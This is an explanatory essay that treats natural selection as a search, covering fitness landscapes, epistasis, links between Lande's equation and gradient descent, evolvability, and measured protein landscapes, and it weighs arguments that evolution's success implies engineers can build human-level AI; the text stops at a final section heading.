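# Evolution as a search process, and what it implies about engineering intelligence

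## What does it mean to say that evolution searched for intelligence?

Natural selection spreads inherited traits through a population when their carriers leave more surviving offspring. Over roughly four billion years it shaped every organism on Earth, including humans, who do mathematics and build computers. Since the middle of the twentieth century, computer scientists and philosophers have often described this history as a search, meaning a very long series of trials among possible organisms in which those that reproduced best became the starting point for the next trials. Some of them argue that if such a crude search found human intelligence, engineers ought to be able to build something equal to it, and in much less time than evolution took.

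To say that evolution searched for intelligence means that intelligence arose in the course of selection for reproduction. The word "search" can mislead, because nothing was looking for intelligence. Selection favours whatever reproduces, so intelligence spread only where, on balance, it helped animals reproduce, and often it does not. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that a cleverer animal may burn more energy and take longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour.

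### Selection and the fitness landscape

Selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more surviving offspring than others. Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the genetic sequence it inherits, from its phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from that sequence. A hare escapes a fox because of its legs (phenotype), but it passes DNA (genotype) to its young.

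A type's fitness is its expected number of surviving offspring, relative to other types in the same environment. Suppose carriers of a new variant in an asexual population have a fitness of 1.1 and everyone else has a fitness of 1.0. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so a variant that starts in 1% of the population reaches 99% after about 96 generations.

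To think about a long series of variants spreading one after another, biologists use the fitness landscape, a picture that the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, recounts that Wright did so partly because his mentor feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genotype and counts genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours.

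A small one fits on a sheet of paper. Take three genes, each with two variants: a or A, b or B, c or C. That gives eight genotypes, one for each corner of a cube, and each edge of the cube is a single mutation. Put the four genotypes with c on the bottom face and the four with C on the top, and write a fitness at each corner:

| | with c | with C |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Ab | 0.90 | 1.20 |
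| aB | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| AB | 1.40 | 1.30 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the arrangement follows an example in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013). The best genotype is ABc, two mutations away from abc. A population at abc cannot get there directly, because A and B each lower fitness alone, but together they raise it. This is an example of epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present.

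From abc, the population can take an indirect route by gaining C (1.10), then A (1.20), then B (1.30), and finally losing C (1.40). This is an adaptive walk, a series of single mutations that each raise fitness. It takes four steps, where the direct route would take two, because the population gains the gene variant C and later loses it.

If abC had a fitness of 0.95 instead of 1.10, all three neighbours of abc would be less fit than abc. That would make abc a local peak, which is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours even though a fitter one exists further away. A population that moves only to fitter genotypes would stay at abc, with a fitness of 1.00, even though a genotype with a fitness of 1.40 is two mutations away.

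According to *Wright’s Adaptive Landscape* (2012), Wright thought real landscapes were full of such peaks because of epistasis, which means that genes that help in one combination are likely to do harm in another. In a passage that Pigliucci reprints, he wrote that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", and that the problem of evolution was how a species gets from there to a higher one. His answer relied on genetic drift, the chance changes in gene frequencies in a finite population. *Wright’s adaptive landscape versus Fisher’s fundamental theorem* (2011) explains that in a small population, drift can carry the common gene combinations down one hill and across a valley to the foot of another.

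The picture has known faults. Wright estimated that an accurate drawing would need about 9,000 dimensions, but his contour map had two. Pigliucci objects that nobody can arrange genotypes on a flat sheet so that each one touches all its neighbours, which leaves the contour lines without a clear meaning. A flat map can also hide ways out of an apparent dead end. If we look only at genes A and B, abc seems to be a dead end in both versions of the cube, but in the first version changing the third gene offers a way out. Finally, the map is fixed while organisms change their surroundings, so Kaznatcheev treats a fixed landscape as valid only over fairly short timescales. He adds that the image of hill climbing is useful for proving theorems but has encouraged people to read a purpose into evolution.

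### Ways of searching

A local search improves a candidate by testing only its near neighbours and keeping the better ones. The adaptive walk on the cube is an example. Each step takes few tests because each genotype has only three neighbours, but the walk can stop at a local peak without detecting that a higher one exists.

An exhaustive search tests every genotype, so it is certain to succeed. On the cube this takes eight tests, but the number doubles with each additional gene. A thousand genes with two variants each allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ genotypes, about 10³⁰¹, although each genotype still has only a thousand neighbours.

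A random search picks each candidate by chance and keeps no record of earlier picks. On the cube it needs eight draws on average to hit ABc. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared random with systematic search using a small puzzle: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and count upwards, or draw numbers at random. The only answer is 81, so counting finds it on the 31st try, while random drawing takes about 150 tries on average. Counting is faster here, but Turing argued that random search does better when there are many solutions, because a systematic search may first have to work through an enormous stretch that contains none. He added that evolution cannot use the systematic method, since nothing could keep a record of the gene combinations already tried.

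Gradient methods need a different kind of space, one in which the candidate is a set of numbers that can change by tiny amounts. If f measures how good a candidate x is, the gradient of f at x lists how fast f rises as each number in x increases. The search then takes a small step in the steepest direction:

new x = old x + (step size) × (gradient of f at old x)

Engineers train neural networks this way, usually by stepping downhill on a measure of error, which is equivalent. Each step uses more information than a step of local search. To learn by trial which of a million numbers to adjust, a local search would have to change them one at a time and run a million tests. For a neural network, a single calculation that takes a few times as much computation as one ordinary run gives the slopes for all million numbers, so they can all be adjusted together. The steps are still small, though, and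 a gradient method can also stop short of the best solution.

### Three point eight billion years

Popular accounts often say that natural selection has been running for 3.8 billion years. The figure most likely comes from the Isua rocks of Greenland, which are 3.7 to 3.8 billion years old and contain some of the oldest possible traces of life. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) describes the signs of life from that period as tenuous. The carbon in the Isua rocks has isotope ratios like those that living things produce, but chemistry without life can produce them too. Heat and strain have also deformed the rocks so much that geologists dispute whether certain dome-shaped structures are microbial. Westall still thinks life very likely existed by then, because better-preserved rocks from about 3.5 billion years ago contain widespread and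 already varied traces of it.

Genetic evidence points to an earlier start. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) dates the organism from which all living cells descend to about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. Moody and colleagues used genes that had duplicated before that ancestor lived. Both copies carry a record of the same later splits between species, so one fossil date can calibrate the family tree in two places. Some earlier studies ruled out such an early date because they assumed that heavy asteroid bombardment 3.7 to 3.9 billion years ago would have killed anything alive. Moody and colleagues reject that limit because the evidence for the bombardment comes from the Moon's craters, and researchers now doubt how intense it was and even whether it happened. They use the collision that formed the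 Moon, 4.51 billion years ago, as the earliest possible date.

Even that limit may be too early. Westall cites a recent redating of the collision to about 4.36 billion years ago, which would leave perhaps 160 million years for life to begin and evolve into the common ancestor. Moody and colleagues estimate that this ancestor had around 2,600 proteins, about as many as a modern bacterium, and an early immune system, so a good deal of evolution had already taken place.

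So 3.8 billion years is more a convention than a measurement. The plausible starting points run from 3.5 to 4.3 billion years ago, all within 15% of the usual figure, and no argument about the speed of engineering depends on a difference that small. The table shows how the time divides up, measured from a common ancestor at 4.2 billion years. Its date for oxygen comes from Westall, and the dates in the rows below it follow the usual reading of the fossils.

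| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since the common ancestor already gone |
|---|---|---|
| Formation of the Earth | 4.54 billion | – |
| Last universal common ancestor | about 4.2 billion | 0% |
| Oxygen builds up in the air | 2.4–2.3 billion | 44% |
| Complex cells (with a nucleus) | about 1.7 billion | 60% |
| Animals | at least 570 million | 86% |
| Nervous systems | at least 550 million | 87% |
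| The genus *Homo* | about 2.8 million | 99.93% |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 99.993% |

The dates for animals and nervous systems are minimum ages, because soft bodies rarely fossilise. Genetic estimates put the first animals as much as 200 million years earlier. Shulman and Bostrom say only that nervous systems are less than a billion years old. On any of these dates, most of the history of life passed before the first neurons evolved.

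### From evolution to engineering

In a 1948 report quoted in Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Alan M Turing*, Turing described an evolutionary search where "a combination of genes is looked for, the criterion being survival value". Two years later he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Nobody would get the machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to the hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

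Turing expected an experimenter's search for intelligence to go faster than evolution. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages", he wrote, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. He thought it equally important that the experimenter need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

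In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) argued as a general rule that where nature has evolved something, designing an equal is "not an impossibly difficult task". Finding the best assembly of parts usually takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parts, but working in stages takes far fewer. For example, thirty parts, each of two possible kinds, allow about a billion designs. Splitting them into three subassemblies of ten and perfecting each separately reduces the count to 3 × 1,024, or 3,072, plus the work of fitting the subassemblies together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design. Moravec argued that evolution also built in stages, from amino acids through proteins and cells to organs and animals, and was subject to the same arithmetic as any engineer.

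He also pointed out that octopuses and their relatives evolved large brains independently of vertebrates, which suggested to him that intelligence is easier to construct than people assume. Then he drew the analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and within decades of the first aeroplanes people had far surpassed them. The examples of evolved intelligence, he wrote, "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same". (He thought machines might match humans within about a decade, which was much too early.)

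In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence "mechanically and non-miraculously". The second is that if evolution can do that, then "we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence (before long)". Chalmers meant the qualifier in the first premise to exclude extraordinary luck as well as supernatural help, so someone can grant that humans evolved by ordinary physical processes without accepting the first premise.

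Shulman and Bostrom bring that assumption into the open, and they separate two arguments that Chalmers's version runs together. What they call the argument from problem difficulty has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Its having done so shows that the task was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. A task that was non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.

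The evolution of intelligence is "non-hard" if a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life would also develop human-level intelligence. At the opposite extreme, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life would ever develop it.

This argument does not specify how engineers will create intelligence, so it depends heavily on the third premise. Shulman and Bostrom note that support for that premise must come from something other than evolution, such as the record of human problem-solving. They also warn that a reader who is already confident that engineers could solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution does not need the evolutionary argument.

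Their second version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest with a claim about computers. An evolutionary or genetic algorithm is a program that copies candidate solutions with random changes, scores them and breeds from the best. The new premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much selection as took place in our ancestry. If so, engineers could obtain human-level intelligence without understanding how it works. Anyone judging whether the computing is affordable would have to estimate how much neural activity evolution involved and how much of it a programmer could skip.

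Both versions need the second premise, but the existence of humans supports it less than it seems to, because anyone who can ask how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was.

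## Is natural selection a local search?

The population on the cube of eight genotypes carried out a strictly local search. Real populations hold many genotypes at once, and in sexual species every birth mixes two of them. Selection still climbs the nearest slope in these populations. Showing this takes a little algebra, starting from an equation that the American population geneticist George Price published in 1970.

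### From Price's equation to hill climbing

Price's equation splits the change in a population's average trait over one generation into two parts:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait and w is an individual's fitness divided by the population average. The covariance Cov(w, z) measures how much fitness and the trait vary together. Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and its offspring's average trait, and E(w Δz) is the average of that difference over all parents, weighted by fitness.

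Suppose half the hares in a population have hind feet 12 cm long and leave one surviving offspring each, while the other half have feet 14 cm long and leave three. Average fitness is 2, so the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. If the young have feet exactly as long as their parents', the second term is zero. The covariance is 0.5 cm, so the mean foot length should rise from 13 cm to 13.5 cm. Counting the young gives the same mean, because one in four has 12 cm feet and the other three have 14 cm feet.

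Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, points out that the equation is only a notation for describing change. It holds for anything whose average changes, so it can't show by itself that populations climb. For that we need assumptions about biology, which Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, sets out in order. First, offspring resemble their parents on average, which removes the second term. Second, the population is bunched closely enough that fitness is roughly a straight line across the range of traits in it. The covariance then equals the slope of that line times the variance of the trait. For several traits at once, the result is an equation that Russell Lande derived in the 1970s:

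change in mean traits = G × β

β is the selection gradient, which lists how steeply the logarithm of fitness rises with each trait. G is a square table of heritable variation, with each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere.

Take hind-leg and foreleg length, both measured in standard deviations. Suppose selection favours longer hind legs (0.5) and shorter forelegs (−0.3), but the two lengths tend to vary together, with a covariance of 0.8:

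- hind legs: 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = 0.26
- forelegs: 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.10

The forelegs get longer even though selection favors shorter ones, because the animals with the best hind legs mostly have long forelegs too. The population still moves uphill, with log fitness rising by about 0.5 × 0.26 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.10. This sum can't be negative, whatever the variances and covariances are. But the available variation makes the population move in a direction about 52 degrees away from the steepest one.

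### Links to gradient descent

Lande's equation has the form of a gradient method, with the population's variation in place of the step size. That resemblance has prompted several attempts to prove an equivalence with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

The simplest proof uses a single network instead of a population. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) add a small random number to each of the network's adjustable values. They keep the change if the network's error falls. If the error rises, they keep the change with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows. As the random changes become very small, the network's average path over many runs approaches that of gradient descent. This happens because the sideways parts of the changes cancel out on average, while downhill changes are kept more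 often than uphill ones. In simulations, the match also held for changes of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) accepts the mathematics but calls the result "scientifically inert for the evolutionary biologist". The rule for keeping harmful changes comes from statistical physics, where a temperature sets how often they survive. In a real population, their survival depends on genetic drift, and so on population size. The objection seems right for the general rule, but it is weaker against a second version in Whitelam and colleagues, which keeps a change only if the error does not rise. That version is close to an adaptive walk. It also follows the slope on average, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

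Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start from population genetics instead. They assume that each individual carries one copy of its genome, that selection is strong compared with drift, and that mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time. They define a class of algorithms that try small random changes and keep the best. On a smooth surface, as the number of tries grows without limit and the changes shrink, each step converges on a step of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a random sample of the data. The fit with biology is looser than the assumptions suggest, because a population with rare mutations takes whichever beneficial mutation turns up and survives its first few generations, rather than the best of an unlimited number. Grimmer adds that this model searches equally in all directions, so it lacks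 the effect of G.

Frank does include that effect. He writes change in general as a metric times a force, plus a bias, plus noise. In natural selection, the metric is the covariance table and the force is the selection gradient. In Newton's method, the metric comes from the curvature, so steps are longer where the surface is flatter. Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, has a bias term for momentum, which carries some of the previous steps into the next one. Frank says that his law is not an empirical hypothesis. Grimmer objects that we can therefore use it to classify methods, but not to determine which of them a living population could carry out.

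Grimmer's own proof starts from biology and arrives at the algorithm. It assumes asexual reproduction, genotypes that vary continuously, mutations that arise regardless of their effects, and a fitness that does not depend on which other types are present. If such a population is split into lineages, each with little variation, each lineage climbs the log-fitness slope with some random drift. The amount of drift must equal the variance that mutation adds minus the change in the lineage's own variance. With exactly this noise, stochastic gradient descent and several relatives of Newton's method faithfully simulate asexual evolution. Adam does so only if its momentum term is changed.

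These proofs make a good case that selection on small heritable differences follows the local slope. They cover only the direction of the steps, and each step takes a population a generation of births and deaths. They also assume a smooth surface, whereas DNA is a string of separate letters. Vanchurin has to assume that the gaps between genotypes can be filled in, and Grimmer's defense is that biologists have successfully treated traits as continuous for a century. The more serious problem is that the proofs of Whitelam, Kucharavy and Grimmer all leave out sexual reproduction.

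### How far a single step can reach

If "local" means changing one letter of DNA at a time, evolution often breaks the rule. The table gives rough distances, counted in letters.

| Change | Letters changed or added in one event | Where the sequence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Point mutation | 1 | a copying error |
| Recombination (humans) | more than a million | the parent's other copy of the genome |
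| Gene duplication | often thousands, rarely a whole genome | the same genome |
| Horizontal gene transfer | often thousands | another lineage, sometimes a distant one |
| Endosymbiosis | a whole genome, probably over a million | an entire other organism |

Recombination is the shuffling of a parent's two genome copies when it makes eggs or sperm. In humans the two copies differ at about three million positions, so a typical egg or sperm differs from either copy at more than a million, while new mutations add only a few dozen differences. But recombination only rearranges variants the parent already has. On the cube, crossing Abc with aBc can produce ABc, the best genotype, in one generation, but crossing Abc with AbC can never produce a B because neither parent has one. Recombination also breaks up the combinations it creates, so when an ABc individual mates with the common abc type, many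 of their offspring will have A or B alone.

In 2014 Chastain and colleagues proved that genes in a sexual population follow the multiplicative weights algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options. The algorithm gives each option a weight and, after every round, multiplies that weight by a factor that reflects how well the option did. It is as if each gene were a player in a game where all players share the same payoff. The options are the gene's variants, and a variant's payoff is the average fitness of the individuals that carry it. Suppose 10% of a population carry a variant and have an average fitness of 1.2, against 1.0 for the rest. The variant's new share is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.90), or 11.8%.

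The original proof required selection to be weak and variants of different genes to occur together no more often than chance would predict. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, removed both conditions. *Making the most of potential* shows that one form of the multiplicative weights update rule is exactly the replicator equation, the standard description of types growing in proportion to their fitness. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) shows that, when each variant's fitness is fixed, the continuous version of that equation climbs the slope of average fitness, rescaled by how common each variant is.

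Whether recombination makes the search non-local depends on whether we track genomes or the frequencies of variants in the population. A child's recombined genome can differ by a million letters from either of the copies it was made from. The frequencies move toward higher fitness only a percentage point or two at a time, and they can get stuck at a local peak. *Game changing mutation* models a sexual population that settles at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own choice. When the players are genes with a shared payoff, this equilibrium is a local peak among the available variants. The population stays near it until a mutation introduces a new variant.

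Gene duplication copies a stretch of DNA that already works. The original gene keeps its function while mutations alter the copy. Humans can tell red from green because an ancestor of apes and Old World monkeys duplicated the gene for one light-sensitive pigment, and the two copies then evolved to respond to different colours. Measured in DNA letters, a duplication is a long jump, but it may barely alter the animal. It also lengthens the genome, which adds dimensions to the search, so a landscape with a fixed number of positions can't represent the result.

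In horizontal gene transfer, an organism picks up DNA from something other than its parents. Bacteria often acquire antibiotic resistance this way, through small rings of DNA that pass between cells and sometimes between species. The recipient gets a working gene that its own ancestors didn't have to evolve step by step.

Endosymbiosis departs furthest from local search. An ancestor of all complex cells took in a bacterium whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that release energy in our cells. This brought together two genomes, each the product of a separate and very long search, in one organism. Most of the bacterium's genes then disappeared or moved to the cell nucleus, and human mitochondria keep just 37. Biologists know of only a few cases in which one organism became a permanent part of another in this way.

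All of the large moves in the table reuse sequences that selection had already tested. A random jump of the same length would almost certainly fail. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, note that most neighbourhoods in natural landscapes consist entirely of genomes that cannot reproduce. New sequences arise mainly by small changes to old ones, so "local" describes their origin well. But evolution also copies and combines existing sequences, so the word is a poor description of how whole genomes move.

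A short step in DNA can also make a large difference to the body. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) cites an experiment in which altering the control of eye development in fruit flies produced fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings. The flies already had the instructions for building an eye, and a small regulatory change switched them on somewhere else.

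### Does evolution improve its own search?

The fruit fly's genome makes some large changes easy because of how earlier evolution organised it. Some biologists go further and argue that evolution gets better at evolving. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) draw on learning theory, which explains how small adjustments in response to reward can store past experience and guide later behaviour. They argue that formal results linking evolution and learning may explain how lineages gain evolvability, the capacity to produce useful heritable variation.

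Watson (2016), in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, observes that mutations can change not only a limb's length but also whether forelimbs and hindlimbs vary together. In Lande's equation, the second kind of mutation changes G. Suppose selection now favours a taller animal and pushes both leg lengths upward with a strength of 0.5. Each length rises by 0.9 if their covariance is 0.8, but by only 0.5 if it is zero. A lineage whose past environments often rewarded height could evolve the higher covariance and then gain height nearly twice as fast. But if selection pushes the two lengths in opposite directions, the same covariance cuts the response from 0.5 to 0.1, so this kind of learning helps only when the new problem resembles the old ones.

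Watson's computer models provide a mechanism for this. Genes regulate one another through a network of connections, and selection strengthens or weakens those connections much as training does in a neural network. This requires only variation and selection acting on the connections, not foresight. Watson concludes that if an eye turns out to be easy to evolve in small steps, that may be because earlier evolution supplied good building blocks. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) makes the more radical proposal that networks of gene regulation, metabolism or ecology can find adaptations without selection, and that selection sometimes only preserves them. It argues that such systems could work this way but does not measure how much adaptation arose this way.

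There is experimental evidence that evolvability can evolve. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) kept four groups of eight bacterial lineages for three years and required each lineage to switch repeatedly, by mutation, between a form that makes cellulose and one that does not. When a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving one.

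In one group, a single lineage took over after acquiring a kind of genetic switch, a repeated seven-letter sequence near the start of a regulatory gene. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the repeat garbled the gene and turned cellulose production on, and losing the copy turned it off again. Extra repeats also made further copying errors there more likely. The gene eventually mutated about 10,000 times faster than it had at the start, with no rise in the mutation rate elsewhere in the genome. As such changes became common, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch in cellulose production. Two of the other groups adapted more crudely, by raising their mutation rate across the whole genome more than 300-fold, and the fourth died out.

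Each mutation on the way to the switch helped the cell immediately, by giving it the form it needed at the time. But the switch could spread only because whole lineages survived or died out depending on their ability to keep changing. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived and think such strict conditions are probably limited in nature. They expect similar conditions for disease-causing bacteria, which must keep changing to survive the immune system, and many of those bacteria carry similar switches.

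Selection may work against evolvability when its benefit comes late. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. They first fixed the mutation rate at 15 different levels and found that about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation gave the best long-run results. Then they let the rate evolve. It settled orders of magnitude below the best value, even in populations that started above that value and passed through it on the way down. In all 50 trials of direct competition, organisms that never mutated drove those with the best rate to extinction within 40 generations. Most mutations that have an effect are immediately harmful, while the rare improvement may take a long time to arrive.

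The failure depended on the landscape. Populations evolved nearly the best rate when there were no valleys or only narrow ones, but not when the valleys were wider, because the wait for an improvement was too long. A changing environment can reduce the conflict between short-term and long-term benefits. Canino-Koning and colleagues found that digital organisms in cyclically changing environments ended up in regions where more mutations led to useful alternatives. Populations that experienced harsh changes were especially quick to switch between familiar forms, but those from milder environments adapted better to completely new environments. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues (2020), certain mutations avoided the conflict altogether by raising both fitness and evolvability, so selection could favour them for their immediate effect.

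Evolution can therefore improve its own search when the same challenges recur or when the improvement brings an immediate benefit. This means that the first animals with neurons started from genomes that earlier evolution had already organised, which matters to anyone who proposes to repeat only the last part of the process. It does not imply that the search improved steadily over billions of years.

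### The case against the word "search"

Deeper objections hold that evolution is not a search at all. The simplest is that a search has a goal and evolution has none. But a local search, such as gradient descent, does not need a description of its end result. The difference is that an engineer chooses the measure of success beforehand, whereas fitness just summarises which types left more offspring.

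A harder problem is that organisms change the conditions under which selection acts on them. When a slightly taller variant of tree appears in a forest, it gets more light than its neighbours and spreads. Once every tree is tall, each gets about as much light as before but has a bigger trunk to maintain. Selection favoured every step, yet the trees end up worse off than when they started, which can't happen to a climber on a fixed landscape. Grimmer's proof excludes such cases by assuming that a type's fitness doesn't depend on which other types are present. It does allow the environment to vary from one generation to the next, and Grimmer borrows the word "seascape" for a landscape that changes in this way.

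Organisms also create opportunities for one another. Once there were tall trees, animals could nest in them, out of reach of predators on the ground. *The World Is Not a Theorem* describes evolution as organisms finding and seizing opportunities that other organisms create.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, build the strongest version of the objection on this. Kauffman had earlier helped create a standard mathematical model of rugged fitness landscapes, the picture they are attacking. They argue that physicists first fix the space of possibilities, such as all the positions and speeds a planet could have, and then write the law of motion within that space. In biology, they say, the variables that matter are the functions of an organism's parts, and nobody can list in advance all the uses a part might have. For example,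 two of the tiny bones in the human middle ear descend from bones that formed the jaw joint of our distant ancestors, and a list of possible uses for a jaw joint would hardly have included hearing.

Selection reveals such a function only after the fact, and the new function changes which others are possible. Longo and colleagues conclude that the space of possibilities keeps changing in ways no one can state beforehand, and that evolution therefore can't have an equation of motion. Kauffman and Roli (2023) repeat the claim in more general terms in *A third transition in science?*. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* also makes the claim, but adds the qualification "if true".

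The claim does not hold for genotypes, which form a fixed space to search. They are strings over a four-letter alphabet, and one can list every string up to any given length. Vanchurin's framework starts from such a finite set. Longo and colleagues rely on the same kind of counting when they argue that the universe could not make every protein of 200 amino acids in 10³⁹ times its present age. With 20 kinds of amino acid there are about 10²⁶⁰ such proteins, a number one can calculate only because the possible proteins can be specified. Gene duplication lengthens the strings, but a list with a higher maximum length already includes the longer ones.

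Nobody can write down the fitness of each string in advance, because it depends on bodies, uses and neighbours that do not exist yet. Local search can still work without information about the whole landscape, because it requires only a difference in reproduction among the variants alive at the time.

The objection does limit what we can conclude from calling evolution a search. Over a few thousand generations in a fairly steady environment, it makes sense to ask how far a population is from a fitness peak. But over billions of years, there was no single fitness landscape with human intelligence at a fixed point on it. Our ancestors' fitness depended on the predators, prey and rivals of their time, so a programmer who wanted to rerun the search would have to supply those too.

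## How far can a local search get in so large a space?

A fairly short protein is a chain of 100 amino acids. Each can be any of 20 kinds, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible proteins of that length. The computer scientist Eric Baum estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Even if each had tried a different one of these proteins, together they would have tried at most one in 10⁹⁰. A more generous count makes little difference. About 10³⁰ bacteria are alive today, and if that many had divided every half hour for 3.5 billion years, they would have produced only about 10⁴⁴ cells.

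Evolution could never have searched the space exhaustively, but a local search has much shorter distances to cover. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours that differ from it by one amino acid, because each position could hold any of 19 alternatives. Any two proteins of that length are at most 100 changes apart. A population's ability to get from one protein to a better one depends on whether there is a route on which every step is an improvement, and on how many steps that route takes.

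### When the order of mutations matters

Suppose five mutations separate a genotype from a peak. They can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and each order is a direct path to the peak. If every mutation is beneficial regardless of the other genes, all 120 paths lead uphill. Biologists call a landscape smooth if this holds everywhere. A smooth landscape has only one peak, and Kaznatcheev notes that a population reaches it in at most as many steps as there are genes.

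Sign epistasis closes some of these paths. It occurs when a mutation is beneficial with some gene variants and harmful with others. On the cube of eight genotypes, gaining A lowers fitness from 1.00 to 0.90 if the genotype contains c, but raises it from 1.10 to 1.20 if the genotype contains C. When two mutations affect each other in this way, as A and B do when the genotype contains c, biologists call it reciprocal sign epistasis. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, review a proof that no landscape can have two peaks without reciprocal sign epistasis. A landscape can have it and still have only one peak, though. The first version of the cube does, because a population can go around the valley by way of C.

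In 2006 Weinreich and colleagues looked for open paths in a real enzyme, the β-lactamase that some bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related drugs. Five mutations together turn a version that gives little resistance to a certain antibiotic into one that gives a lot. The researchers built all 32 combinations of these mutations and measured the resistance of each. According to Srivastava and colleagues, resistance rose at every step on only 18 of the 120 direct paths. A population needs only one open path, so 18 may be plenty. But the researchers started from a combination they already knew worked well, so they could not learn how often a good combination has no open path leading to it.

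### A rugged landscape that populations could climb

To find that out, one has to measure a whole region of the landscape, not just the paths to one chosen peak. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) did this for a small part of a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The gene encodes dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the bacteria need for growth and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They varied nine DNA letters, which specify three neighbouring amino acids, giving 4⁹ = 262,144 possible genotypes. They then grew bacteria carrying all these variants together in a low dose of the drug and sequenced the DNA before and after to see which variants had become more common. This gave a fitness value for 99.7% of the genotypes.

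About 93% of the variants had an enzyme that did not work. Papkou and colleagues kept the working variants and the non-working variants one mutation away from them, and analysed the largest connected set, which had 135,178 genotypes and 514 peaks. Of these peaks, 408 were less fit than the ordinary enzyme and only 74 had high fitness. By Wright's reasoning, most populations should have become stuck on a low peak.

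Of a million simulated adaptive walks from random starting points, 76.5% reached a high peak, after 5.6 mutations on average. In a more realistic simulation, where several mutants could compete at once, the figure was 73.1%. Much of this success is due to one position in the enzyme, where all the high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids. Acquiring one of these was the first step in 78% of the successful walks. The average genotype also had about 1,200 shortest uphill paths to high peaks and only two to low ones.

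Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the simulation and got almost the same figure, but they dispute that it is typical. They ran the same kind of simulation on five other measured landscapes, including those for a sea anemone's fluorescent protein and the part of the coronavirus spike that attaches to human cells. They counted the highest 14% of peaks as high, as in the DHFR study. Across the six landscapes, the share of walks that reached a high peak ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. On landscapes with completely random fitness values it was about 25%, only slightly below the lowest of the six.

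Li and Zhang also think the DHFR landscape is less rugged than it looks. Papkou and colleagues had calculated that a random landscape would have about as many peaks as the measured one, which has 514. But when Li and Zhang shuffled the measured fitness values among the genotypes, they got 5,913 peaks on average, or 1,487 if they shuffled only the values of the working variants.

Westmann and colleagues (2024) found another landscape that is both rugged and navigable, in the DNA sites bound by the bacterial protein TetR. The DHFR result is therefore not unique, but nobody yet knows how common such landscapes are. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) adds that laboratory maps often measure a stand-in for fitness under simplified conditions, so a path that is open in the laboratory may not be open in nature.

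### Why many peaks need not be a trap

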